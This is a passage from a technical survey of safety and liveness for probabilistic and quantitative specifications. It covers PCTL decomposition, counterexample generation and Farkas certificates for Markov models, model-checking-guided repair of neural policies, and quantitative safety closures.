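For PCTL formulas without nested probability bounds or strict bounds, Katoen and colleagues give an algorithm that writes out both halves of the decomposition. It uses the *weak until* operator W. A run satisfies a W b if it satisfies a U b or if a holds forever. The closure rules are:

| Formula | Closure |
|---|---|
| P≥q(a U b) | P≥q(a W b) |
| P≤q(a W b) | P≤q(a U b) |
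| P≤q(a U b) and P≥q(a W b) | no change |
| P≥q(X a) and P≤q(X a) | no change |
| Φ ∨ Ψ | cls(Φ) ∨ cls(Ψ) |

The first rule holds because runs that are still in a at the cut may all reach b later. A cut refutes P≥q(a U b) only if runs with total probability above 1 − q have already left a without reaching b, and it refutes P≥q(a W b) under the same condition. For the first rule to hold, some state must satisfy b. For the second, there must be a state where neither a nor b holds.

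Take the requirement P≥0.8(¬crashed U finished). The algorithm first rewrites a formula as a conjunction of parts that contain only disjunctions. This one already has that form, with a single part. The closure rule then gives the safety half:

P≥0.8(¬crashed W finished).

It means that the agent crashes before finishing with probability at most 0.2. The liveness half is the original formula or the negation of the safety half:

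P≥0.8(¬crashed U finished) ∨ P<0.8(¬crashed W finished).

Three agents show how the halves divide the work.

| Agent | Probability of U | Probability of W | Safety half | Liveness half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The running example | 0.9 | 0.9 | holds | holds |
| Works forever | 0 | 1 | holds | fails |
| Crashes at once with probability 0.3, otherwise finishes | 0.7 | 0.7 | fails | holds |

If the requirement also capped the total crash probability at 0.15, the cap would be its own closure, so it would go into the safety half unchanged and add only a tautology to the liveness half.

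The safety half of a conjunction can be weaker than the conjunction's closure. For example, no tree satisfies both "a until b" and "a without b until neither holds" with probability one, so the closure of this conjunction is empty. But a tree in which a always holds and b never does satisfies both weak-until versions.

The published proof that the liveness half is live also contains a mistake. It relies on a lemma that any nonempty intersection of two liveness properties is live. The lemma fails for "b now, or eventually always a" and "b now, or infinitely often not a", each with probability one. Both are live, but their intersection is "b now", which no continuation can satisfy if the first state lacks b. The algorithm is still correct, because one can continue every leaf of a finite-depth tree through states that settle each pending "until", by reaching its goal or breaking its first condition.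 Each "until" then has the same probability as its weak version, so every part of the original formula agrees with its closure, and the liveness half holds.

### Nested formulas

Probability bounds can also appear inside other bounds. Katoen and colleagues define a safe fragment of PCTL that allows this. It contains:

- labels and negated labels;
- conjunctions and disjunctions of safe formulas;
- P≥q(X Φ) and P≥q(Φ W Ψ), if Φ and Ψ are safe;
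- P≤q(Φ U Ψ), if the negations of Φ and Ψ are safe.

Every formula in the fragment is a safety property. For example, P≥q(Φ W Ψ) is violated when the probability of reaching a state where both Φ and Ψ fail is above 1 − q. Since Φ and Ψ are safe, each of these failures can be detected at a finite depth, and finitely many paths to them have a total probability above 1 − q. Katoen and colleagues also prove the converse, that every safety property expressible in PCTL without strict bounds has an equivalent formula in the fragment.

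The protocol requirement P=1(G(try → P≥0.9(X delivered))) belongs to this fragment. Delivery is a good thing that must happen, as in a liveness requirement, but here it has a deadline of one step.

Strict bounds are also outside the fragment because PCTL cannot always express their closures. Katoen and colleagues compare two chains that start in a. One moves to b or c with probability 0.5 each. The other moves to b or c with probability 0.4 each and otherwise stays in a, so it also ends in each with probability 0.5. Neither satisfies "a until b with probability above 0.5". The first chain shows this after one step, when c already has probability 0.5. In the second, the probability of c stays below 0.5 at every finite depth, so the chain belongs to the closure. To separate the two chains, a formula would have to express that c reaches probability 0.5 only in the limit, which takes infinitely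 many "next" operators.

Liveness has no comparably neat fragment. Katoen and colleagues give a smaller one that contains only liveness properties but misses some, and a larger one that they prove covers all the liveness properties of PCTL but that also includes formulas that are not live. The smaller fragment starts from formulas such as P≥q(F a) and accepts P≥q(Φ U Ψ) only if the goal Ψ is live. Its formulas are all live because a tree can be extended to satisfy every one of them by continuing each leaf so that every possible combination of labels almost surely recurs forever.

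This fragment excludes P=1(P=1(F a) U b) because its goal b is not live. But the formula as a whole is live, since every leaf can be continued to a state where a and b both hold. The larger fragment includes it by accepting an "until" formula if either side is live, but this rule also accepts some formulas that are not live.

For example, suppose every state is red, green or blue, and the requirement is that, with probability at least 0.5, the run stays in states from which it almost surely visits both red and green, until it reaches a state from which it almost surely remains blue. The first condition is live, so the larger fragment includes this formula. But each state has only one color, so a run from a state that meets the first condition must still visit red or green later with probability one. Such a state can't lead directly to permanent blue. Only a run that is blue from the start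 can therefore satisfy the requirement, and a red first state rules it out.

### No algorithm can recognize liveness

To exclude such cases, Katoen and colleagues proposed testing whether certain formulas are satisfiable, meaning that at least one Markov chain satisfies them. In 2014 nobody knew whether an algorithm could test this for all PCTL formulas. Brázdil, Forejt and colleagues had found an exponential-time algorithm for formulas whose only bounds are zero and one in *The Satisfiability Problem for Probabilistic CTL* (2008), and conjectured that the general problem was also decidable.

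One difficulty is that some formulas have only infinite models, such as "with positive probability the agent never crashes, although a crash always remains possible". No finite chain satisfies this formula, because an agent in a finite chain can have a positive probability of never crashing only if it can reach states from which a crash is impossible. The agent with hazards 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on satisfies it, since its probability of never crashing is 1/2.

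The conjecture was wrong, because *The Satisfiability and Validity Problems for Probabilistic Computational Tree Logic* (Chodil and Kučera, 2025) proves that satisfiability is highly undecidable. Even a hypothetical device that solves the halting problem could not decide it. The proof translates a simple machine with two counters into a PCTL formula that is satisfiable exactly when the machine can execute certain instructions infinitely often. The formula represents each counter value as a pair of probabilities. The result holds even if "eventually" and "always" are the only temporal operators. *The General and Finite Satisfiability Problems for PCTL are Undecidable* (Chodil and Kučera, 2024) had already shown that no algorithm can decide whether a formula has a finite model.

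It follows that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary PCTL formula is live. The formula "eventually Φ with probability one" is live exactly when Φ is satisfiable. If some tree satisfies Φ, attaching it to every leaf of any finite-depth tree produces a tree that satisfies the whole formula. If no tree satisfies Φ, no tree satisfies the whole formula either. An algorithm that decides liveness would therefore decide satisfiability.

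This doesn't rule out an exact liveness fragment. Recognizing safety is also undecidable, because if the label b does not occur in Φ, then "Φ, and eventually b with probability one" is a safety property exactly when Φ is unsatisfiable. The safe fragment avoids this problem because it only has to contain at least one equivalent formula for each safety property, not every way of writing it. Liveness may or may not have a similar fragment, but the filter that Katoen and colleagues proposed cannot serve as an algorithm.

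### One policy or all policies

In a Markov decision process, each policy produces its own tree. Katoen and colleagues left such models to future work. To apply their classification to them, one must first say which policies a requirement covers.

If the crash probability must be at most 0.1 under every policy, one policy and one finite cut of its tree can refute the requirement. If only one policy has to meet the bound, a refutation must rule out every policy. In a finite MDP, a finite depth is still enough for this bound. As n grows, the lowest probability of a crash within n steps that any policy can achieve rises to the lowest achievable probability of ever crashing. If that limit is above 0.1, the n-step minimum also exceeds 0.1 for some n, which proves that no policy meets the bound.

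The inner and outer bounds in a nested formula may refer to the same policy or to different ones. Ohlmann, Hamel-de le Court and Belardinelli (2026), in *Synthesis of Safety Specifications for Probabilistic Systems*, look for a single policy that satisfies the entire formula. Most earlier methods for finding safe policies handle only bounds on the probability of reaching bad states. A nested formula can also limit how much risk an agent may take along the way.

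In one example, an agent has two options. The first leads to permanent safety with probability 1/2 and otherwise to a state from which the agent fails with probability 1/2. The second leads to permanent safety with probability 2/3 and otherwise to certain failure. The requirement is that, with probability at least 7/12, the agent always stays in states from which its chance of avoiding failure is at least 7/12.

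The first option avoids failure more often, with probability 3/4 instead of 2/3. But half of its runs enter the even-odds state, where the chance of avoiding failure is below 7/12, so it violates the requirement. The second option satisfies it, because 2/3 of its runs never enter a state that risky. A nested bound can thus allow one policy and exclude another that fails less often overall, so designers who care about the overall probability of failure must bound it separately. An agent can compromise here by picking each option half the time, which meets the nested bound exactly and avoids failure with probability 17/24, or about 0.71.

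Ohlmann and colleagues find such policies by adding information to each state of the MDP. Each enlarged state records which subformulas must hold there and, for every temporal condition, a lower bound on the probability of satisfying it from there. Local rules connect these records. For a weak until, for example, the bound must be zero if neither the first condition nor the goal holds. If only the first condition holds, the bound may not exceed the average of the bounds at the next states, weighted by transition probability. If a policy satisfies the rules at every state it can reach, all the recorded bounds are correct.

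This works because a run satisfies a weak until if the first condition holds forever. The same rules would not prove an ordinary until, because an agent that works forever could pass a recorded bound of 0.9 for "eventually finishes" from each state to the next without ever finishing.

The rules cover the safe fragment, but the search algorithm covers only the part that Ohlmann and colleagues call continuing PCTL. Continuing PCTL excludes disjunctions and "next", and it requires the first condition of a weak until to still hold when the run reaches the goal. The algorithm starts from states where a policy can keep the necessary labels true forever with probability one. It then works backward to compute which combinations of probabilities a single policy can achieve at the same time. Every combination it finds is achievable. If some policy satisfies every bound in the requirement with a little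 room to spare, the algorithm finds a suitable policy after finitely many rounds. If no policy satisfies the requirement, the published loop never stops, so a long search without a result does not show that no suitable policy exists.

Ohlmann and colleagues tested the algorithm on a simulated robot crossing slippery grids of 7 × 7 and 9 × 10 cells. On the smaller grid, the best policy for the nested requirement sent the robot down a corridor with a higher average risk of reaching an unsafe edge but a lower chance of entering a cell from which that risk was high. They could not compare the algorithm with another method because no earlier one handles these formulas.

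For the whole safe fragment, finding a suitable policy is NP-hard even if policies may depend only on the current state. If policies may depend on the whole history, nobody knows whether any algorithm can always decide if a suitable one exists.

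## What proves that a probability bound has been broken?

One crashing run refutes "the agent never crashes", but refuting "the agent crashes with probability at most 0.05" requires a set of crashing runs whose total probability in a model of the agent is above 0.05. Since the bound is a safety property, finitely many finite runs are always enough to refute it.

### Collecting the most probable paths

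*Counterexample Generation in Probabilistic Model Checking* (Han, Katoen and Damman, 2009) shows how to find a set of paths in a Markov chain whose total probability breaks the bound. Each path is the start of a run, up to its first crash. No path is the start of another, so their probabilities can be added. The goal is to find the smallest such set and, among sets of that size, the one with the highest total probability.

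The method gives each transition with probability P the length −log P. Logarithms turn products into sums, so the length of a path is −log of its probability, and the most probable path is the shortest one. Dijkstra's algorithm finds this path, and related algorithms list the next shortest paths in order. The method adds up the paths' probabilities and stops once the total exceeds the bound. No other set of the same number of paths can have a higher total, because no unlisted path is more probable than a listed one.

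In the running example, the agent keeps working with probability 0.90, finishes with probability 0.09 and crashes with probability 0.01 at each step. With natural logarithms, a step where the agent keeps working has length 0.105 and a step where it crashes has length 4.605. The shortest path to a crash is therefore the one that crashes at step 1, the next shortest crashes at step 2, and so on. The k shortest paths have total probability 0.1(1 − 0.9^k).

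| Bound on the crash probability | Paths needed to refute it | Total probability of the paths |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 7 | 0.0522 |
| 0.09 | 22 | 0.0902 |
| 0.099 | 44 | 0.0990 |
| 0.0999 | 66 | 0.0999 |

The list grows by about 22 paths each time the gap between the bound and the true value of 0.1 shrinks tenfold. Its length has no upper limit, and no finite list refutes the strict bound "below 0.1".

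If the requirement has a deadline, such as "within 50 steps", the shortest path may have too many steps. Han and colleagues then use a variant of the Bellman–Ford algorithm, which finds the shortest paths with at most one step, then at most two, and so on up to the deadline.

### When the list is too long or misleading

The lists can become very long. Han and colleagues tested their method on a protocol in which processes elect a leader. Each process picks a random identity, and the highest identity that only one process has picked wins. If every identity picked is shared, all the processes pick again. With four processes and two identities, 8 of the 16 possible combinations elect a leader and the other 8 lead to another round, so 8 paths elect a leader in the first round, 64 in the second and 8^R in round R. Refuting the claim that the processes elect a leader with probability at most 0.99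 takes about 1.8 million paths.

One remedy is to describe many paths with a single regular expression. In the running example, "keep working any number of times, then crash" covers every crashing path. The repeated part contributes a factor of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 and the crash a factor of 0.01, so the total probability is 0.1, and this one expression is enough to refute every bound below 0.1.

A list of the most probable paths can also mislead an engineer about which part of the model to fix. *Significant Diagnostic Counterexamples in Probabilistic Model Checking* (Andrés, D'Argenio and van Rossum, 2008) gives an example in which the left branch leads to an error with probability 0.4 and the right branch with probability 0.6. The requirement allows an error probability of at most 0.5. The six most probable paths all take the left branch, because the right branch spreads its probability over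 a great many paths, each with probability at most 0.006. An engineer who started at the top of the list would work on the left branch, although no change there can bring the error probability below 0.6. Andrés and colleagues therefore group paths that differ only in how they move around inside a loop, which gives two groups with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4.

### Critical subsystems

The main alternative to a list of paths is a critical subsystem, a part of the model that breaks the bound by itself. A subsystem keeps some of the model's states and redirects every transition that leaves this set to a harmless final state. This cannot raise the probability of a crash, so if the subsystem breaks the bound, the whole model does too.

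In the running example, the states *working* and *crashed* are enough to refute every bound below 0.1, including 0.05 and 0.099. The crash probability x from *working* satisfies x = 0.01 + 0.9x, so it is 0.1 even without *finished*.

A smaller subsystem is usually easier to understand. One can minimize the number of states, the number of transitions or the sum of the two. Ábrahám, Becker and colleagues (2014), in *Counterexample Generation for Discrete-Time Markov Models*, call a subsystem "minimal" if it has the fewest states or transitions, and "smallest" if it also has the highest error probability among the minimal ones.

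Finding a minimal subsystem is hard. Funke, Jantsch and Baier (2019) proved in *Farkas certificates and minimal witnesses for probabilistic reachability constraints* that deciding whether some subsystem with at most k states breaks a bound is NP-complete, even in Markov chains without loops. Their proof translates the clique problem, which is to decide whether a network contains a given number of points all linked to one another. In the resulting chain, the start leads to the points, each point leads to its links, and the links lead to the goal. For a fixed number of points and links, a subsystem has the highest probability of reaching the goal if it contains both ends of each of its links, so a suitable threshold tests for a clique. An efficient algorithm exists for tree-shaped chains.

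Engineers usually write a model as a short program that generates the states, so even a minimal subsystem may have thousands of them. *High-Level Counterexamples for Probabilistic Automata* (Wimmer, Jansen and colleagues, 2015) instead looks for the smallest set of program commands that breaks the bound. Engineers must change at least one of these commands to repair the model, and may need to make further changes because other commands may also break the bound. Finding the smallest set is NP-complete too.

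### Naming the policy

In an MDP, a counterexample must also specify how the agent acts. Suppose the working agent can choose between careful and fast work, and that fast work sometimes leaves it stuck:

| State and action | Keeps working | Finishes | Crashes | Gets stuck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working, careful | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Working, fast | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Stuck | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

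The requirement limits the agent's crash probability to at most 0.12 under every policy. An agent that always works carefully crashes with probability 0.1, and one that always works fast crashes with probability 0.2. Adding the probabilities of both policies' crashing paths would give 0.3, which no policy reaches. The paths in a counterexample must therefore all belong to one policy. For a bound on the probability of ever reaching a bad state, Andrés and colleagues use the policy that maximizes this probability. It needs only one fixed action per state, so applying it produces an ordinary Markov chain of the same size.

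A single policy may not be enough to refute a more complex formula. Suppose an agent must press one of two buttons, and one always causes a crash while the other always causes a leak. The requirement is "a crash has probability at most 0.5 under every policy, or a leak has probability at most 0.5 under every policy". Both halves are false, because one policy always presses the crash button and another always presses the leak button. But under any single policy the two probabilities add up to 1, so at least one of them is at most 0.5, and that policy alone doesn't refute the requirement.

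Chadha and Viswanathan (2008), in *A Counterexample Guided Abstraction-Refinement Framework for Markov Decision Processes*, use a small MDP as the counterexample. Finding the smallest one is NP-complete, but finding one from which nothing more can be removed takes only polynomial time.

### Certificates from linear inequalities

A critical subsystem shows where the problem is, but checking that it breaks the bound is as hard as checking the original model. Model checkers are also complex and sometimes contain bugs. Funke and colleagues therefore add a certificate, a list of numbers that anyone can check with simple arithmetic.

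In the example, let w and t be the maximum crash probabilities from *working* and *stuck*. Each must be at least as high as the probability that any available action gives:

- careful: w ≥ 0.90w + 0.01
- fast: w ≥ 0.80w + 0.02t + 0.03
- stuck: t ≥ 0.5

The maximum probabilities are the smallest nonnegative numbers that satisfy all three inequalities, so a linear program can find them. They are w = 0.2 and t = 0.5.

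Proving that w exceeds 0.12 takes less work. The second inequality is equivalent to 0.2w − 0.02t ≥ 0.03, and multiplying it by 5 gives w − 0.1t ≥ 0.15. Since t cannot be negative, w is at least 0.15, which breaks the bound. The certificate is the list of multipliers for the three inequalities, (0, 5, 0).

In general, let A be a matrix with a row for each pair of a state s and an action a, and a column for each state that is not final. The entry in column s is 1 minus the probability of staying in s. The entry for any other state is minus the probability of moving there. Let b list the probability that each pair leads directly to a crash. The maximum crash probabilities z then satisfy Az ≥ b. A certificate that the crash probability from the starting state exceeds λ is a list y of nonnegative multipliers such that

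yA ≤ δ and yb > λ,

where δ is 1 for the starting state and 0 for the others. These two conditions prove the violation, because

λ < yb ≤ yAz ≤ δz = z(start).

A certificate exists whenever the bound is broken. If the maximum crash probability is above λ, no nonnegative z satisfies both Az ≥ b and z(start) ≤ λ. By Farkas' lemma, a theorem about linear inequalities, the inequalities in an unsolvable system like this one can be combined, using nonnegative multipliers, into a contradiction. These multipliers give y. If the bound holds, a z that satisfies the inequalities is a certificate of that. Such a z is a simple case of the supermartingale certificates that also work for infinite models.

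The nonzero entries of y identify a critical subsystem and a policy. In the example, the entry 5 is for working fast in the state *working*, so the subsystem keeps this state and the policy is to always work fast. The entry for *stuck* is 0, so the proof would still hold if getting stuck were harmless.

Refuting a bound of 0.18 also requires *stuck*. The multipliers 0, 5 and 0.1 give w ≥ 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.2. They are also the expected number of times the agent takes each action when it always works fast, namely five fast steps and 0.1 visits to *stuck*.

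Funke and colleagues prove that this correspondence holds in general, so a certificate with as many zeros as possible gives a minimal subsystem. To find one, they attach a 0-or-1 switch σᵢ to each entry yᵢ and require yᵢ ≤ Kσᵢ, where K is an upper bound on all entries. Setting a switch to 0 forces its entry to 0. Minimizing the sum of the switches is a mixed-integer linear program, in which some variables must be whole numbers.

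These exact programs hit the 30-minute time limit on almost all of the Markov chain tests. A faster approximate method first minimizes the sum of the entries. It then solves the program again with each entry weighted by the reciprocal of its previous value, which pushes small entries toward zero. On a file-transfer protocol with 15,875 states, the older tool Comics reported errors or ran out of memory at higher thresholds. The approximate method used less than 200 megabytes in the Markov chain tests, and its running time did not depend on the threshold.

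### Refuting a lower bound

Evidence against a requirement that the agent finish with probability at least 0.95 must show that the probability of never finishing is above 0.05. A set of finishing runs with a total probability below 0.95 is not enough, because the set may leave out other finishing runs. In the running example, a crashed agent can never finish, so the same seven crashing paths refute this requirement too.

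An agent may also fail to finish because it loops forever. Han and colleagues first search the chain for regions that contain no goal state and that no run can leave. They then collect the most probable paths into these regions, as they do for crashes.

Proving the violation here requires both the paths and the fact that the loop has no exit, which one can check in a finite model. The paths alone are not enough because "finishes with probability at least 0.95" is a liveness property, and no finite-depth tree can refute it. If the property included a deadline, paths that miss the deadline would be enough.

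### Several requirements at once

An agent must often satisfy several bounds under the same policy, such as reaching a goal with probability at least 0.9 while encountering an error with probability at most 0.2. *Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-Objective Queries in Markov Decision Processes* (Baier, Chau and Klüppelholz, 2024) extended Farkas certificates to such combinations. A certificate that a suitable policy exists is a single list y that meets all the bounds at once.

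To prove that no policy meets every bound, the certificate assigns each objective a weight and shows that the weighted sum of the probabilities is too low under every policy. For example, suppose each run can complete only one of two tasks, and the agent must complete each with probability at least 0.6. With both weights equal to 1, the sum is at most 1 under any policy, but meeting both bounds requires a sum of at least 1.2.

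These certificates also yield critical subsystems and policies. The policies may need memory, because the right action may depend on whether the agent has already reached one of its goals. The 2024 work also covers long-run average rewards. An earlier tool, SWITSS, computes certificates and small subsystems for only one requirement at a time.

Baier, Chau and colleagues (2025), in *Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-objective ω-regular Queries in Markov Decision Processes*, went on to cover omega-regular properties, such as "the server answers every request". Their method has three steps:

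1. It combines the MDP with an automaton for each property, so that each state also records the information needed to judge the properties.
2. It finds the end components and determines which properties a policy can satisfy together by staying in each one forever.
3. It collapses each maximal end component into a single state, with an exit to a final state for each set of properties that a policy can satisfy there.

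The question is then whether a policy can reach the right final states with high enough probabilities, which the 2024 certificates can settle. Further certificates confirm that the end components are correct. For a finite model, a liveness requirement can therefore have a finite, checkable refutation, although no finite observation of the agent would refute it.

A C++ tool built on the model checker Storm implements the method. For LTL formulas on Markov chains, it also finds minimal subsystems using automata that accept each run in at most one way. This takes exponential space in the worst case, whereas earlier methods could take doubly exponential space.

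### Repairing learned policies

The same methods apply to a neural network that chooses an agent's actions. COOL-MC, a tool that connects learned policies to Storm, starts in the initial state and runs the network to get its action. It adds the states that this action can lead to, then does the same for each of them. This produces a Markov chain, and Storm computes the probability that the chain meets the requirement. If the probability is too low, engineers or another program can change the network and check it again.

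Gross (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, applied this cycle to small, untrained networks whose weights a language model (DeepSeek-V4-Pro or Kimi-K3.1-Pro) wrote directly as numbers. In all 18 runs on a slippery grid, a taxi task and a simplified stock market, the first network already reached the goal with the highest possible probability, so no corrections were needed after model checking.

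Six further runs added a safety requirement to the taxi task: with probability 1, the taxi had to complete two jobs without ever carrying a passenger on less than 4 units of fuel. All six runs ended with a network that met this requirement, and only one needed feedback from the model checker. In that run, the first network met the requirement, but the language model then edited the weights to match a list of optimal actions. The edit raised the share of states in which the network chose an optimal action from 37.9 to 98.4 percent, but lowered the probability of completing both jobs safely to 0. One round of feedback restored it to 1.

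The feedback consisted of the computed probability, the network's actions in up to 200 reachable states and one simulated episode of at most 60 steps. It did not identify the states that caused the violation. A single bad run was a complete counterexample here because the required probability was one. The network also failed on almost every run, so the episode probably showed what went wrong. One episode would be much less useful for a bound such as "crashes with probability at most 0.05", because a policy that crashes with probability 0.1 breaks the bound even though 90 percent of its runs contain no crash. A critical subsystem would identify the relevant states and actions, but Gross's method does not compute one.

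Without this information, the language model must infer which states are dangerous. In *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking*, Gross and Spieker (2026) tested three open-weight language models on questions about seven small environments, such as which of two states is safer. A reasoning model answered 85 percent of the questions correctly, and the smallest model did worse than random guessing.

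Each check also covers only the model and requirement given to Storm. Gross gave a third job to the six networks written for two taxi jobs, and four completed it with probability 1 and two with probability 0. The original check could not reveal this difference because it stopped after the second job.

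## How does the split extend to specifications that assign a value?

The requirements so far classify runs, or whole systems, as acceptable or unacceptable. Many specifications instead assign a value, such as how long a server takes to answer, how much power a device uses or how much reward an agent collects. *Quantitative Safety and Liveness* (Henzinger, Mazzocchi and Saraç, 2023) extends safety and liveness to such specifications. *Safety and Liveness of Quantitative Properties and Automata* (Boker, Henzinger and colleagues, 2023) develops the theory further and shows what algorithms can decide.

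A quantitative property Φ is a function that gives each infinite run w a value Φ(w). The values may be numbers, including plus or minus infinity, or come from any ordered set in which every collection of values has a least upper bound (sup) and a greatest lower bound (inf). An ordinary property is the special case in which acceptable runs have the value 1 and all others 0.

### Claims that a prefix can refute

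Instead of asking whether a run is acceptable, one can now ask, for each value v, whether the run's value is at least v. After a prefix u, the highest value still possible is

best(u) = sup of Φ(uw′) over all continuations w′.

A prefix refutes the claim "at least v" if best(u) is not at least v. It refutes the claim "at most v" if the lowest value still possible, the inf over all continuations, is not at most v. There are four definitions:

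- Φ is *safe* if, for every run, some prefix refutes each false claim "the value is at least v".
- Φ is *co-safe* if, for every run, some prefix refutes each false claim "the value is at most v".
- Φ is *live* if every run with a value below the top value ⊤ has at least one false claim "the value is at least v" that no prefix refutes.
- Φ is *co-live* if every run with a value above the bottom value ⊥ has at least one false claim "the value is at most v" that no prefix refutes.

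Here ⊤ and ⊥ are the least upper bound and greatest lower bound of the values that Φ takes. If the only values are 0 and 1, the definitions of safe and live reduce to the classical ones. A property that always has the value ⊤ is both safe and live, and no other property is. If a run had a value below ⊤, liveness would require a false claim about that value that no prefix refutes, but safety requires every such false claim to be refuted by some prefix.

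The claims must say "at least v", not "more than v". The claim that a run's value is more than its actual value is always false, but refuting it requires best(u) to fall to exactly that value after finitely many steps. Often best(u) only approaches the value, just as the crash probability in the running example approaches 0.1 without reaching it.

### Response times

Suppose a run consists of requests, grants, clock ticks and other events, and the response time of a request is the number of ticks before the next grant.

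The *minimum* response time is safe. Once the server has answered a request after 3 ticks, the minimum can't be higher than 3, which refutes the claim that it is at least 4, whatever happens later. The minimum is also co-live, because the server may always answer a later request instantly and bring the minimum down to 0.

The *maximum* response time is co-safe, since a request that has already waited 5 ticks refutes "at most 4". It is also live, since no prefix refutes "at least v". Any prefix can continue with a request that waits forever, which makes the maximum infinite.

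The *average* response time is both live and co-live. After any prefix, the average can still become infinite if a request waits forever, or 0 if the server answers every later request at once. No finite observation can therefore refute a claim that the average is at least or at most a given value. Boker and colleagues also derive this from a general result that a property is live and co-live if its value doesn't depend on any prefix of the run. That result applies here only to runs with infinitely many requests. A run with just two requests needs the direct argument, because both requests affect the average forever.

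The classification depends on how the values are ordered. Shorter response times are usually better, and reversing the order so that shorter times count as higher values makes maximum response time safe. This matches the ordinary view that "no request ever waits more than 10 ticks" is a safety requirement.

### The tightest safe bound

As a run goes on, best(u) can fall or stay the same but never rise, because a longer prefix leaves fewer continuations. The limit of this falling bound is the safety closure of Φ:

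cls(Φ)(w) = inf of best(u) over all prefixes u of w.

The closure is the least safe property that is nowhere below Φ, which takes three steps to prove.

1. It is an upper bound. The rest of w is itself one of the continuations of each prefix u, so best(u) is at least Φ(w) for every u.
2. It is safe. If cls(Φ)(w) is not at least v, then best(u) is not at least v for some prefix u. Every run that starts with u has a closure value of at most best(u), so u refutes the claim for the closure as well.
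3. No safe upper bound is lower. A safe property Ψ equals its own closure. Otherwise some run w would have Ψ(w) below cls(Ψ)(w), and no prefix could refute the false claim that Ψ(w) is at least cls(Ψ)(w). If Ψ is also nowhere below Φ, then cls(Ψ) is nowhere below cls(Φ), so Ψ isn't either.

Boker and colleagues also show that a property is safe exactly when its value on each run is the infimum of scores assigned to the run's prefixes. For the minimum response time, a prefix's score is the response time of the latest request, or infinity if that request is still waiting. When the values are real numbers, safety is the same as upper semicontinuity, which means that a run sharing a long enough prefix with w cannot have a value much above Φ(w).

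Henzinger and colleagues also define safety with a tolerance α. A property is α-safe if, whenever a run's value is below v, the best value still possible eventually falls below v + α. The closure of such a property exceeds it by at most α.

### Every property is a minimum of two

For values, the minimum takes the place of the intersection in the classical decomposition theorem:

Φ(w) = min(cls(Φ)(w), Ψ(w)),

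where Ψ(w) is ⊤ if Φ(w) equals cls(Φ)(w), and Ψ(w) is Φ(w) otherwise. The equation holds in both cases, because the closure is never below Φ.

To see that Ψ is live, take a run w with Ψ(w) below ⊤. Then Ψ(w) = Φ(w), which is less than cls(Φ)(w), so the claim "Ψ(w) is at least cls(Φ)(w)" is false. But no prefix u of w refutes it, since the best value of Φ after u is at least cls(Φ)(w) and Ψ is at least Φ everywhere.

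Boker and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a device that stops operating if an error occurs. Its value is the highest power level that it uses again and again. Suppose the levels are 0, 1 and 2 watts, and the device stays at 0 after an error.

| Run | Value | Safety closure | Liveness part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns to 2 watts forever, no error | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Settles at 1 watt, no error | 1 | 2 | 1 |
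| Has an error | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The property isn't safe, because no prefix of the second run refutes the claim that its value is at least 2. It isn't live either, because an error refutes any claim that the value is above 0. The closure depends only on whether an error has happened, and the liveness part measures power use on the runs without errors.

Response times can be combined in the same way. Let the value be the average response time if no request waits more than 10 ticks, and 0 otherwise. The closure is 10 until a request exceeds the limit, because every later request could still take exactly 10 ticks. After that, the closure is 0. The liveness part is the average response time on runs that stay within the limit and 10 on all others.

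The decomposition is not unique. If there are at least two observations, a and b, every property is also the minimum of two live properties. One raises the value to ⊤ on runs that eventually repeat a forever, and the other does the same for b. This split is useless for monitoring because neither part has a bound that falls as observations arrive. Using the closure puts as much as possible into the part that finite observation can check.

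### One threshold at a time

If every two values are comparable, as with real numbers, a quantitative specification Φ is safe exactly when, for every value v, the set of runs to which Φ assigns at least v is a classical safety property.

If Φ is safe, the set of runs with value at least v is a safety property for every v, because a prefix that refutes "at least v" has no continuation in the set. If Φ is not safe, some run w has a value below some v, although best(u) is at least v for every prefix u of w. If every prefix of w has a continuation that reaches v, then w has no bad prefix for the set, so the set is not a safety property. Otherwise, some prefix has continuations that come arbitrarily close to v without reaching it, and the same argument works for a slightly lower threshold between Φ(w) and v.

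The theorem can fail if some values are not comparable. Boker and colleagues add to the numbers from 0 to 1 a value x that lies between 0 and 1 but is not comparable to any number strictly between them. Their specification Φ assigns x to the run aaa…, 2^(−k) to a run that contains k a's and ends in b forever, and 0 to all other runs. After two a's, the possible values are x and numbers up to 1/4, so no continuation has a value of at least 1/2. But the least upper bound of x and any number strictly between 0 and 1 is 1, so best(u) stays at 1 along the run aaa…. Φ is therefore not safe, even though each threshold gives an ordinary safety property.

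For liveness, the two notions agree if every prefix has a continuation that attains the best value still possible, as is the case for the automata discussed below. Comparability of values alone is not enough. For example, let the value of a run be its number of a's, or 0 if there are infinitely many. This property is live because every prefix can be followed by any finite number of a's. But no run has the top value, infinity, so the set of runs that reach it is empty and therefore not live.

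### Three earlier definitions

Boker and colleagues compare their definitions with three earlier proposals. One is from Weiner and colleagues (2013), who studied automata that add up costs on finite words. They call a property v-safe if every execution with a cost of at least v has a prefix that guarantees this, and safe if it is v-safe for at least one v. Checking v-safety is undecidable for nondeterministic automata of this kind, whereas checking safety under Boker and colleagues' definition, which covers all thresholds, is decidable for all the common classes of quantitative automata.

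Li, Droste and Lei (2017) worked with more than two truth values. Their definition of safety is equivalent to the newer one, but their definition of liveness is weaker, requiring only that the safety closure be above ⊥ on every run. Suppose a run has value 1 if it contains c, 2 if it contains b but not c, and 0 if it contains only a's. A value of at least 1 always remains possible, so the property is live in their sense. But once c has occurred, the value is fixed at 1, which rules out a value of at least 2, so the property is not live under the newer definition. The newer decomposition theorem is therefore stronger, because its liveness part must meet the stricter definition.

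For safety, Gorostiaga and Sánchez (2022) required prefixes to rule out wrong values one at a time. For example, let the value of a run be the step of its first alarm, or 0 if there is none. On a run without alarms, the first n steps rule out the values 1 to n, so every wrong value is eventually ruled out and the property is safe in their sense. It isn't safe under the newer definition, because an alarm may still come after any prefix, so no prefix rules out that the value is at least 1. Their liveness is stricter than the newer one, since it requires every value except those at or below the true one to remain possible forever. Because their safety is so permissive and their liveness so strict, not every property splits into a safe part and a live part.

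The threshold claims are more useful in practice because an operator usually needs to know whether the value will be high enough, and ruling out exact values one at a time may never establish that.

### What algorithms can decide

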